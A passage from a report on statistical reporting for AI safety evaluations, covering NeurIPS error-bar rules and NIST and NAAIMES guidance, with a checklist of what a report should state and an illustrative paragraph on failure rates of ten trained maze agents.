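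### What conferences and public bodies ask for

*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces the guidelines on error bars from the checklist that authors fill in for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Under these guidelines, authors should report error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least their main claims. They should explain which source of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates.

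These rules would have prevented several of the ambiguities in earlier sections, but they set no minimum number of runs or levels. An author can train one agent, draw error bars from its repeated episodes, and truthfully answer yes as long as the paper explains where the bars come from. This is true even if the paper's main claim is about the training method.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST's statistical guidance (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), recommends explicit statistical models, which can split the variance by source and estimate how difficult each test item is. According to a summary by the research lab Future Ethics, the guidance's core advice is for evaluators to choose a model openly, disclose its assumptions and in some cases report the results of several models.

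A second NIST document covers testing more broadly. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models and agents. Princeton University researchers responded with findings on how reliably agents behave in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover interpreting results or testing agents. It refers readers to the NIST draft and other documents for agent tests, although many of its own practices also apply to agent tests.

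Researchers therefore still have to calculate their own sample sizes, using the power calculation for a comparison or based on the highest tolerable failure rate for a single agent.

### What a report should state

A reader needs the following to judge a safety result:

- what the result is meant to hold for, and which generator, version and settings produced the levels
- what counts as a failure, and who or what detects it
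- the numbers of training runs, training levels, test levels and episodes per level, and the number of templates or other clusters
- the average failure rate with a 95% interval, how the researchers computed the interval, and which sources of variation it covers
- the failure rate of every training run, or at least the worst one and the number above the limit
- the results for each dangerous kind of level, and for the worst levels on fresh episodes
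- the largest violation, if violations differ in size
- how well the agents did their task
- how the researchers chose settings and checkpoints, which comparisons they made, and how they counted crashed or missing runs

Most of this fits into one paragraph. For the ten mice, with some invented details added, it could read:

> The researchers trained ten mice with different training seeds, each on its own 10,000 mazes from version 2 of the generator. They tested the final checkpoint of every run on the same 1,000 held-out mazes, ten times per maze. An episode counts as a failure if the simulator registers the mouse on the trap. The average failure rate was 11% (95% interval 2% to 24%, from a bootstrap over mice and mazes). Eight mice failed in 1% to 3% of episodes and two in 38% and 58%. Two of the ten mice exceeded the planned limit of 5%, and the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the share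 of such mice is 3% to 56%. The researchers also used these episodes to pick each mouse's worst 50 mazes, then ran ten new episodes on each. In the new episodes, the failure rate averaged 21% for the eight safer mice and 97% for the other two. The mice reached the cheese in 85% of the original episodes. These results apply to mice from this training method in mazes from this generator and do not support calling the method safe. The published data include the result of every episode.
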